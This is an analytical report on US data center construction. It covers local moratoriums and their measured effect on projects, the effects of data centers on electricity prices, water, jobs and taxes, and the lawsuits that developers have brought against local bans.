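Current construction also lags behind policy changes. A data center can take more than four years to go from land purchase to completion, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The buildings going up in mid-2026 had mostly been approved before that year's wave of local moratoriums, so any damage from the moratoriums would appear in construction figures from 2027 onward.

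### Grid queues, transformers and missing pipelines

Many data centers are late for reasons other than local opposition. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found 140 projects, with 16 GW of demand, that developers planned to finish that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that the firm expected delays for 30 to 50 percent of them because of power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition. Only 5 GW was under construction at the time, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and developers had apparently not started the other 11 GW. Sightline's database contained only nine cancelled projects. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) still reported that half of the year's capacity could be late.

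Electrical equipment is one of the slowest items to arrive. Power transformers take 128 to 144 weeks and switchgear, which controls and protects circuits, takes 45 to 80 weeks, according to the vendor blog Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Introl's headline conflicts with CBRE's record half-year, perhaps because the two cover different periods. Introl also attributes $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects to 54 local moratoriums, but that figure is Data Center Watch's total for the period up to March 2025, before nearly all of the moratoriums existed.

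Few developers would pay for a transformer before knowing whether they can build, so the wait for one would usually start after a pause ends. If a developer did order one during a six-month pause, and it took two and a half years to arrive, the pause might not delay the opening at all.

Grid connections cause similar waits. At the end of 2025, Wood Mackenzie found that developers were focusing on projects they already had instead of proposing new ones because the queues had grown so long. Money could become another limit. Egan reports that Alphabet and Meta alarmed investors in the summer of 2026 by spending more cash than they brought in. But his colleague Foluso Nwanguma, who leads the firm's data center research, blamed a rise in postponements and cancellations on public opposition and government efforts to slow construction.

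Knuhtsen and colleagues think the talk of delays is badly exaggerated. They say Sightline's list must be missing a great deal, because the two largest builders alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their forecast of what the biggest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent, and their forecast for data centers that companies rent out changed by less than 5 percent.

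In their view, opponents mostly stop projects that have no equipment on order and no agreement for a grid connection. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data center industry, agrees that cancellations usually come during land acquisition, zoning and planning. In Wisconsin, for instance, Cloverleaf dropped a site in Greenleaf in January 2026 and QTS dropped one in DeForest a few weeks later, both after residents and local officials objected. Neither company had spent anything on construction.

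Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that moratoriums cover places where little would have been built anyway. The Indiana counties of Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White had no data centers and only early-stage proposals. Maine had less than 5 MW planned statewide when its legislature passed the moratorium that the governor vetoed. The argument is weaker for Denver and Seattle, where companies already had plans to build.

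SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and has a reason to belittle rival estimates, but the point about early-stage projects is a good one. Still, a forecast for the end of 2026 cannot show how much resistance matters, because a project that a council refuses today might not have opened until 2029. If developers have proposed far more data centers than the grid can supply, a refusal mostly frees up power for another project. But if sites with willing neighbors become the main shortage, each refusal reduces the country's total capacity.

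Several problems can delay a data center project at once. Nebius planned to have 100 MW running at a campus in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW in mid-December, because suppliers were late and installation took longer than planned. Core Scientific blamed delays at its site in Denton, Texas, on permits, bad weather and a redesign for new chips.

Opposition played a bigger part at Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers planned to generate their own electricity at two gas plants, whose stated emissions were low enough to avoid the stricter permit for major polluters. That permit applies from 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but state officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The state received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July 2026. Oracle dropped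 the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which also need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

Oracle was still telling investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. They say that organized opposition slowed every step, and the thousands of comments almost certainly had some effect. But the emissions were too high and the pipeline had no route, and both problems would have existed without the opposition. A tracker could fairly call the project delayed, but nobody could determine how many months of the delay the opponents caused.

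### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Miklian's November 2026 study is the best attempt to answer this with data because it includes projects that nobody opposed. He combined four sources (the project lists Server Country and Compute Atlas, federal air-permit and facility records, and data from the research group Epoch AI) and merged entries for the same development, which left 2,191 projects. He could assign 2,156 of them to 703 counties, and he matched those counties to the 603 local restrictions in his policy records.

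He distinguishes several outcomes opponents might achieve. A council can adopt a restriction that doesn't cover the disputed project, or one that covers it but only delays it. The developer can abandon the plan, or the council can approve it on new terms. His main comparison is simpler and uses only whether the records show that construction had started by October 2026. Of 898 projects with a known county and announcement month, 388 had started, developers had cancelled 95, and 415 remained at the announcement stage.

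Miklian then picked out the 110 projects where the county, or a city or township inside it, adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after. He divided these by whether his sources recorded any action by opponents in the county before the first restriction.

| Projects | Number | Started | Share started | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
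| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 | 47% | |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 | 16% | 7.9 points lower |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 | 24% | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 | 3% | 20.2 points lower |

Most of the raw gap of 31 percentage points comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their reported size, the gap shrank to 7.9 points. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher, so early restrictions may prevent a good deal of construction or none. The interval also included zero each time he tried other time windows and policy dates.

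Construction started on 17 of the 71 projects where residents organized before the council voted, and on only one of the 39 where he found no earlier opposition. He had expected the fewest starts where residents organized before the vote. The adjusted difference is 18.8 percentage points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Miklian suggests that residents often organize when a company files for a permit, and by then the project may be too far along for a moratorium to stop it. If such a project goes ahead, that doesn't show that protest helped the developer. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more in March 2026 but let two projects already in permitting continue, so those two may well be built. A council that acts before residents have organized may catch projects at an earlier stage.

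The records of opposition are also weak. Language models checked 100 entries from one of his four sources and rated the cited text as fully supporting the named group in only seven and partly supporting it in ten. If the sources missed protests in many counties, some of the 39 projects should be grouped with the 71.

All these results are correlations. A county where a data center is unpopular may adopt a moratorium and also process permits slowly, and a developer without financing or a grid connection may cancel regardless of what the council does. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22 percent), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9 percent). But ten of the 24 cancellations came before the restriction and six came in the same month, so the restriction could have caused at most 14. Construction dates are even less useful, because the start month is unknown for 15 of the 18 projects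 that started.

Miklian also matches projects to restrictions by county, so he counts every project in a county as affected even if only one city there acted. Of the 175 pairings between these projects and a restriction, only 39 involve a rule adopted by a county government. He also counts a Nebius project in Independence, Missouri, that the city's moratorium expressly exempts. Excluding it widens the gap slightly, to 8.8 points. Such errors put unaffected projects in the affected group, which would usually make a real effect look smaller.

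Miklian also writes that restrictions adopted within six months of a project's announcement are more effective than later ones. His published comparison does not test this, because many of the 788 other projects never faced a restriction. Only 15 of the 110 projects had been public for a full year, so a much better answer should be possible by the end of 2027.

### What local news changes

Judging by Miklian's coverage figures, residents of counties with several news outlets probably hear about projects sooner. In 15 counties, reporters gave the date of a hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead. Residents attended or spoke in 11 of those counties.

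Opposition also appeared earlier in counties with news coverage of the project. Miklian found that citizen action had begun by the month of the announcement in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and 9 of 96 without it. This could be because reporting brings people out, because protest attracts reporters, or because nobody recorded the protests in counties without journalists.

In 43 counties, local outlets reported on data center disputes a median of ten months before the first recorded project there. Some of those articles may have concerned disputes elsewhere. Miklian says resistance succeeded more often than average in these counties, but that there are too few cases to be sure. Coverage made little difference to how often counties adopted restrictions.

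News can influence local decisions, as in Waterloo, Iowa, where residents pressed for a moratorium after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. The council approved it seven weeks after Iowa Public Radio reported on a pause in nearby Linn County.

### When a company says it will build elsewhere

A company that needs a site can play localities against each other, which Miklian calls forum shopping. It tells officials it will invest elsewhere unless they improve the terms, and officials who want the tax revenue compete to keep the investment. He cites earlier research showing that states and cities often paid incentives for location decisions that companies had already made.

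A company's threat to leave works only on people who want the project. Residents who oppose a data center would be glad to see the company leave, and most do not expect to work there, so a council that answers to them can let it go. Miklian adds that bargaining power shifts over time. Once a company has bought land and signed contracts, leaving becomes expensive, which should help the council. But a permit can lock in the company's right to build under the old rules, which helps the company.

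This part of the study is an argument that its data do not test. Miklian did not record threats to leave or track companies to their next sites. Birmingham and Independence, two of his main examples, exempted projects already under review, so neither council found out whether those companies would have left. Many officials still want to compete for data centers, as in Montgomery County, Missouri, which has large tax waivers for Google and Amazon.

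### Projects that moved next door

Companies that leave a site may not go far. Tract, CRG and Google all stayed in the same state. Tract found another site near Buckeye within three months, CRG took a proposal to Festus after withdrawing from St. Charles, and Google used annexation to switch from Linn County's jurisdiction to Palo's. Residents near the first site can get everything they wanted, while the industry loses some months and the cost of a second application.

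Moves like these inflate the totals for blocked projects. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal nearby as a new project, so the original still counts as blocked even if the company builds the second one. If opponents delay the second proposal, its value is added to the total too. The total could therefore include the cost of one data center twice, even if the company eventually builds it at full size. When the replacement is smaller, part of the original project is lost. DC Blox's new plan near Richmond, for example, covers 65,000 square feet, a third of the 195,000 it first wanted.

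The best-known move across a state line is xAI's expansion from Memphis into Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the city. The company had expanded into Southaven well before the Memphis council passed its pause, and it was still building in Memphis that autumn. This timing fits poorly with the claim, sometimes made, that Memphis drove the project away. Complaints about xAI's gas turbines in Memphis may have made Mississippi more attractive, as may have available land and a site for power generation close to its existing data centers. Without the company's own records, it is safer to call this an expansion than a displacement.

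Developers find it harder to move a project as neighboring towns adopt their own pauses, sometimes because of a project across the border, as Superior, Wisconsin, did. They may then look to places such as Texas, where counties have little power to refuse them. Industrial Info Resources was tracking $638 billion of planned construction in Texas, about a quarter of the national total. Developers surely have other reasons to choose Texas, including land and energy, and nobody appears to have traced how many of its projects started elsewhere.

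## Measured effects on bills, water, jobs and taxes

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about electricity, water and noise, while supporters talk about jobs and taxes. Researchers have studied the effects on electricity in the most detail, and these are also the effects a town can do least about.

### How one large customer changes other people's bills

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much power it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year for power lines, substations and plants, and sells 10 billion kWh a year. It must charge 5 cents per kWh to cover those costs. A 300 MW data center campus running around the clock would buy another 2.6 billion kWh a year. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, it can spread the same $500 million over 12.6 billion kWh, and the charge falls to just under 4 cents. An average household would save about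 $108 a year.

If the utility has to build a power plant and new lines that add $200 million a year in costs, the charge rises to about 5.5 cents and the household pays about $56 more. The break-even point is roughly $131 million a year in new costs.

In this example everyone pays the same charge per kWh. In practice, state utility commissions set different rates for different kinds of customers, and a commission could make the campus pay the whole $200 million, in which case households would pay no more than before.

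Data centers can also raise household bills where utilities buy power in a regional market. The most expensive generator needed at a given hour sets the price for all power sold in that market, so a new data center can raise the price of every kWh in the region, even if it pays for its own lines.

### Household rates up to 2024

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centers slightly lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from utilities.

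Comparing states directly would be misleading because companies may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers instead used the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers tend to be built near the cables. After accounting for a state's population and economy, if highway mileage has no other connection to electricity prices, it can help separate the effect of data centers from the reasons companies chose a state.

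Watten and colleagues report that doubling a state's data center capacity cut residential prices by 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 12.1 percent. Their coefficient gives the percentage change in price for each 1 percent change in capacity, so a doubling would cut prices by about 2.4 percent. They also say that data centers lowered rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but that figure uses their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for those years is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3 percent.

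The highway assumption is the weak point because states with long highways may also have cheap land for wind farms or pipelines, which would lower prices without any data centers. The result held up when the researchers allowed for new wind, solar and gas plants. But a comparison of changes within each state showed an effect about a tenth as large, and a test of year-to-year changes showed none. It seems safer to conclude that data centers did not raise average household rates through 2024 than that they lowered them.

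In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a report funded by the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and similarly found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. Their firm, E3, had earlier found no such subsidy in Virginia. It also calculated that four Amazon sites each paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that there are few studies, that many show only correlation, and that costs could shift to households in the future.

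Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that utility rates hide subsidies for technology companies. It recommends that states review special contracts more strictly, require data centers to buy power under published rates, and make utilities disclose their data center forecasts. Special contracts can be hard for outsiders to check, so subsidies may exist even where no one has found evidence of them.

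Local averages may also differ from state ones. A Georgia Tech study that E3 reviewed found that electricity rates rose slightly, on average, in a subset of counties after their first data center opened. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor 2026) reports an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that existing data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices by 3 to 5 percent nationwide, and by more near the main clusters. By 2028 the increase could reach 20 percent with moderate construction, or 50 percent if companies build what they have proposed and use it heavily.

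Wholesale prices can rise while household rates stay flat or fall, because wholesale power is only part of a bill and the fixed costs are spread over more sales. But the fixed-cost savings depend on spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, and their data end before the large price increases in PJM reached customers.

### The dispute over PJM's capacity auction

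PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power at times of peak demand. It pays power plants to be available in a future year, normally three years ahead, and uses a forecast of demand to decide how much to buy. Utilities then pass the cost on to their customers.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers added to the cost of each auction. The trade publication Utility Dive reported these estimates. The July 2024 figures below come from subtracting one auction's figure from the total for two auctions.

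| Auction | Total cost | Due to data centers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| July 2025 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The $6.3 billion in the latest auction comes to about $95 for each of PJM's 66 million residents, though businesses pay part of it. A price cap, which resulted from a lawsuit by Pennsylvania's governor, now limits how far new demand can raise the price, so the falling share does not mean that data centers matter less. Without the cap, the latest auction would have ended at $554.72 per megawatt-day instead of $325, according to Techstrong.it.

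About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction was for capacity to serve data centers that companies had not built but might open in time for the delivery year starting in June 2027, Utility Dive reported. The monitor estimated that speculative forecasts raised the price by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised it by 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). If some of the planned data centers never open, customers will still have paid to keep power plants available for them.

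Other analysts attribute less of the increase to data centers. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the price increase between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26 to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to plant retirements and changes in market rules. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blamed both data centers and supply chain problems after the December auction left it with a 14.4 percent reserve instead of the 20 percent it wanted. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that errors in PJM's model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a rival model.

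These explanations are more compatible than they seem. When supply barely covers demand, either building fewer data centers or retiring fewer power plants would keep the price down, so data center growth and plant retirements can each account for half or more of the same increase.

Utility Dive reported that wholesale electricity in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54 percent from 2024, and that capacity made up about 16 percent of the total. Based on its figures, energy costs rose by around $14 billion and capacity costs by about $8 billion.

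In March 2026 seven large technology companies pledged at the White House to protect other customers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

PJM had also planned a one-time purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover its shortfall. In September, federal regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large customers, and by early November analysts at Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).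 Later that month, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction as well, until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

A single town has almost no influence on any of this. The July 2026 auction secured 138,318 MW, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). A council that refuses a 300 MW campus reduces that total by 0.2 percent, and only if the developer doesn't build elsewhere in the 13 states.

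### What moving a data center does to prices in Texas

A model of the Texas grid tests more directly whether location matters. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated the grid with all 371 data center projects announced in the state, a combined 38.9 GW, running by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh from May to October. A household with average American usage would pay about $85 more over those six months, and most Texans use more electricity than that household in summer. About two-thirds of the increase comes from wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines.

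The researchers also placed the same 5 GW of new demand at six different locations, one at a time. When the grid could add both power plants and lines, average systemwide wholesale prices rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour wherever the demand went. A town that turns away a data center would therefore save its residents very little on wholesale prices if the developer built it elsewhere in Texas. The cost of the new plants and lines varied more, from $137 million a year in Austin to $252 million in Childress, a small town in northwest Texas.

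Refusals could reduce the increase if enough of them kept projects out of Texas altogether. With three-quarters of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 to 0.76 cents. With one-quarter, it falls only slightly further, to 0.67 cents, so most of the reduction comes from removing the first quarter of demand.

State rules could achieve about as much without stopping data center construction. In the model, letting companies build gas plants beside data centers reduced the total household increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, while leaving data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year used. The gas plants would also add emissions in the towns where they are built.

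The effect on the national economy would be small. Data centers could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030 by raising electricity prices, according to *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026).

### Water on the hottest day of the year

American data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, or about 47 million gallons a day, according to *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp 2026), an article on the free-market blog Truth on the Market. Very few data centers can have used the 5 million gallons a day that opponents often mention, because ten using that much would have exceeded the national total.

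But a national total is a poor guide to a town's water supply, as Depp himself points out. Waterworks have to meet demand on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling also uses the most water. A hypothetical town might be able to treat 4 million gallons a day, while its residents use 2 million on an average day and 3.5 million in a heat wave. A data center that averages 300,000 gallons a day would add only 15 percent to the town's annual use. But if it needed a million gallons a day during the heat wave, the town would be half a million gallons a day short.

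Officials need the developer's figures for both peak daily and annual water use, and they need to know how much of that water evaporates and how much returns to the river or aquifer. The one-time fill can also matter. In the disputed Hood County request, it was more water than the site would then use in a year and a half.

A city that runs its own waterworks can limit a data center's peak water use, charge it for new pipes or refuse it service. The city can also require a cooling system that uses less water, but such systems often need more electricity, and the power plants that supply it may use more water elsewhere.

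### Noise, air pollution and house prices

A town can regulate noise without a national study because it can measure the sound itself. It can set a limit at the property line, ask the developer to model the noise before construction, and take readings once the fans are running. White County, Indiana, restricts the hours for generator tests, a rule that works regardless of how loud the average data center is. Enforcement is the weak point, because a town can hardly shut down a $1 billion data center for exceeding the limit by a few decibels.

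Air pollution from a data center depends mainly on how it gets its power. One that runs gas turbines all day pollutes much more than one that buys electricity from the grid and occasionally tests its diesel generators. In Memphis, residents who already faced a high risk of cancer worried that xAI's turbines would make the air worse. A community group began its own monitoring, and the NAACP sued the company, according to Brookings. State agencies issue the air permits, but a council can often decide how close to homes a company may put its turbines. It has no say over turbines outside the city, even when their pollution drifts in.

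The effect on house prices is harder to establish. *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI* compares house prices, among other things, across counties from 1995 to 2020, before the largest AI campuses were built. Even a good county study could miss the losses that neighbors worry about, because a large loss for the 30 homes nearest a site would barely change the average for a county with 30,000 homes. White County's 20-year guarantee of nearby home values does not require an estimate of the effect, since it pays out only if a loss occurs.

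### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers create some local jobs, but fewer than many supporters claim, according to a Brookings report that The Regulatory Review summarizes. Some types of data center need steady help from local technology contractors, while others need little upkeep and mostly provide temporary construction work.

Google's $15 billion project in Montgomery County, Missouri, involves at least ten temporary construction jobs for every permanent one and about $75 million of investment per permanent job.

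Forecasts of local employment also depend on the method. Many add up the construction jobs, the suppliers' jobs and the jobs supported by those workers' spending. But some workers may be displaced from other jobs, as when an electrician leaves a hospital project to work on a data center. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that methods that account for displacement usually produce smaller estimates of job gains.

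The economic gains also depend on where a data center opens. In research described in Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared counties' employment, wages and business activity after data centers opened. Metropolitan counties captured most of the gains, while many rural ones saw only limited improvement, Benzinga reported. This is probably because cities already have the contractors and suppliers a data center needs. The finding gives officials less reason to expect a boom in rural areas, where most new data centers are planned.

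The industry's own job estimates are much larger. A PwC study for the Data Center Coalition linked 5.5 million American jobs to the industry in 2024, about 1 million of them direct. Depp, who opposes moratoriums, cautions that these are not new jobs caused by data centers and that the figures are not a forecast for any one project.

### Who collects the taxes and who gives them up

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the usual example of a place that has gained large tax revenues from data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that the industry supplied about 31 percent of the county's revenue, and that the state had given up $928 million in sales tax in a single year through its data center exemption. The county collects property tax on the buildings and servers, while the state bears most of the cost of the exemption, so a project can benefit Loudoun greatly even when it is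 a poor deal for Virginia. Few other counties can expect the same result, because Loudoun has the largest cluster of data centers in the world.

Local tax abatements are riskier for the town or county that offers them. If the abatement persuades the company to come, the county gains whatever tax it still collects, but if the company would have come anyway, the county loses everything it waived. Suppose the full tax on a data center's equipment is $30 million a year and the county waives 70 percent. It gains $9 million a year in the first case and loses $21 million in the second. On the equipment tax alone, the county comes out ahead on average only if there is more than a 70 percent chance that the company would not have come without the waiver.

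Google's project in Montgomery County also has a 70 percent waiver, but its true break-even chance is lower because the company will still pay tax on its land and buildings. Officials seldom know how likely a company is to leave, though, and the company has reason to exaggerate the risk. The Regulatory Review reports that some researchers think state incentives cost more than data centers bring in.

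### Which effects a town can control

| Effect | Who mainly decides | What a town or county can do | What it can't control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, light and traffic | Town or county | Set limits and setbacks, or refuse the site | A site just over the boundary |
| Water | City utility or water district, sometimes the state | Limit peak use, charge for pipes, or refuse service | Private wells, and rivers it shares with neighbors |
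| Air pollution | State environmental agency | Keep turbines away from homes, where state law allows | Emission limits, and turbines elsewhere |
| Electricity bills | State commission, grid operator and federal regulators | Very little, unless the town owns its utility | Regional prices and the rates other customers pay |
| Jobs | The company | Negotiate local hiring or training | How many permanent workers the site needs |
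| Taxes | County, city and state | Refuse or reduce an abatement | State exemptions |

Local officials have good reason to refuse a data center over noise or its location, and often over water. Electricity is a weaker reason, although it is one of the public's main worries, because if the project moves to a neighboring county on the same grid, residents may pay much the same bills and receive none of the tax revenue.

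### Moratoriums as a remedy

Brookings sees moratoriums as useful only if officials use the time for work such as collecting data, making projects more transparent and negotiating community benefit agreements. It also wants states to protect electricity customers with rules instead of relying on companies' voluntary pledges. Many local measures don't meet Brookings' condition for usefulness, since few of those Bommarito studied require any assessment of water or energy use.

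A town can use a moratorium to prepare for oversight, so it doesn't have to choose between them. A council can't order a state commission to change electricity rates, but it can stop accepting applications while it writes a noise limit. A developer who applies before the limit exists may never have to comply with it. Brookings itself says that researchers lack access to companies' data, and a company has a much stronger reason to share its figures before it gets a permit than afterward.

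The AI Now Institute supports local moratoriums but considers them incomplete. Developers can move to a nearby place with weaker rules, and higher electricity costs can spread across a utility's whole territory. The institute therefore wants states to pause construction too, and it favors a national moratorium.

States have the same problem as towns. PJM covers 13 states, so if Maryland stopped building data centers, its residents would still help pay for the ones in Virginia. A national moratorium would avoid this, but it would also stop projects in places that want them, such as Montgomery County. The Texas results suggest that states can reduce the effect on bills by changing where power plants go and who pays for transmission. A local pause can still prevent noise and water use next to a site, even if the developer moves.

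Depp also thinks that a rejected data center will go somewhere else, but he concludes that moratoriums are pointless. He argues that they build no power plants or transformers, and that a town that refuses a data center loses the investment while still paying its share of regional grid costs. He would charge data centers for the costs they cause. Utilities could require long contracts, minimum payments, deposits and exit fees, and towns could apply the same noise and water rules to every large industrial user. Some utilities already charge this way. E3 counted at least 38 special electricity rates for large customers, 30 of them introduced in 2025 and 2026.

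He argues more carefully than most of the industry. He would abolish special tax breaks for data centers, and he accepts that secret deals have given residents good reason to be suspicious. He is also right that an overloaded queue needs better screening. In Texas, only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans.

But charging the right price requires the power to set it, and a town without its own utility never has that power over electricity. Where a town does have the power, it may need a few months to write the general rules that Depp prefers. PJM's experience in the autumn of 2026 also suggests that waiting can reveal something about which projects are genuine, which Depp denies. Within about five weeks of the postponement, utilities had cut their forecasts so far that the planned purchase might shrink by 90 percent. The postponement may not have caused those cuts,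 but if PJM had bought the full 6,800 MW on schedule, customers could have paid for most of it unnecessarily.

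## Lawsuits and laws that override local refusals

A town's refusal of a data center lasts only if it survives any lawsuit and the state leaves the town's powers alone. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4-1 against rezoning farmland for a data center. Five weeks later, the township settled a lawsuit on terms that reversed that result and let the developer build. Fortune mistakenly attributes the vote to residents and says construction started anyway.

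Developers across the country have since challenged moratoriums in federal court, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. They usually argue that the local government had no power to act, skipped a required step, shut out a lawful business, ignored rights the developer already had, or took property without paying for it.

### When a county had no power to act

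Hill County, Texas, repealed its one-year moratorium eight days after the developer RCM Hill sued. RCM Hill argued that Texas counties have no police power of their own and that no state law lets them halt development. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) calls this perhaps the best argument developers have against county rules. K&L Gates advises investors in such projects, but the county's own attorney also questioned the moratorium at the meeting where commissioners passed it, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*.

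The size of the claim probably mattered as much as the argument. RCM Hill sought $100 million in damages, about a hundred times the nearly $1 million it said it had invested, The Texas Tribune reported. County leaders said they repealed the moratorium to protect taxpayers from that liability, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

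Hill County has replaced its moratorium with a checklist that requires developers to report their expected water use, traffic and noise, and to notify nearby residents. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) points out that the county may lack the power to require even this. County Judge Shane Brassell still considers the moratorium a success, because it gave the county time to write the checklist and because some of the less desirable projects left.

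Local officials often give up on a pause without being sued. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed after the county attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid less than two months after the county board approved it. That put the board on track to consider a $5 billion data center proposed by Hut 8 (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Counting only court cases would miss both examples and understate how much the law restrains local governments.

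A similar argument looks weaker in Minnesota, where a statute lets cities halt a land use for up to a year. Eagan adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026, and in June a data center owner sued, claiming that the city had no authority to impose it. The owner is seeking $50,000 in damages, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). The owner will probably have to show that Eagan failed to meet the statute's conditions.

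### Missing evidence and skipped steps

A local government with the power to impose a pause can still lose in court over how it used that power. In September 2026, a court struck down the emergency moratorium in Imperial County, California. Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that state law requires proof that the public already faces an urgent danger, and that the county had not supplied enough of it. Other local governments could have the same problem, since many of the texts Bommarito studied contain no findings.

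Imperial County responded by drafting a new moratorium that addresses the court's concerns. A developer who wins on procedural grounds may therefore gain only a few weeks, though that could be long enough to file an application under the old rules.

Hawkins County, Tennessee, banned data centers and cryptocurrency mines by resolution after residents objected to an 8 MW bitcoin mine, according to WPLN. ExoticRidge, the company behind the mine, sued in federal court. Its lawyers at the Beacon Center of Tennessee, a conservative think tank, argue that the ban was really a zoning ordinance that required the county to follow state zoning procedure, including proper notice. They also call the ban arbitrary because the county left more harmful industries alone. The county's lawyers say the county can regulate harmful land uses, but they advised commissioners to clarify what they had done and why,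 according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit*.

The township of Andover, New Jersey, adopted a redevelopment plan that allowed a data center on one site, then unanimously banned data centers after residents objected. About six weeks later, a developer who had been interested in the site since 2022 sued, alleging that the process behind the ban was invalid, The Township Journal reported.

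### Shutting out a lawful use

Courts seldom overturn a refusal to rezone. But two days after Saline Township voted against rezoning land for a data center, the developer Related Digital and the landowners sued, relying on a Michigan rule against exclusionary zoning.

Michigan's zoning statute bars local governments from completely prohibiting a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the community or the surrounding area, unless they have no suitable location for it. A lawyer for the township told residents that the surrounding area could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. A township of about 2,300 people may not need a data center, but need is much easier to show for a county with several cities.

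Saline had an industrial zoning category that would have permitted the data center, but it had zoned no land in that category and had no plans to do so. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reported that the complaint called the category "mere window dressing".

The plaintiffs also planned to add a claim for damages to the landowners if the township did not settle. One resident complained that the township's lawyers had frightened the board by mentioning a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. A judgment of that size would have been about $22,000 per resident in Saline. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, had called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible". The board voted 4-1 to settle, and only the supervisor, James Marion, voted no.

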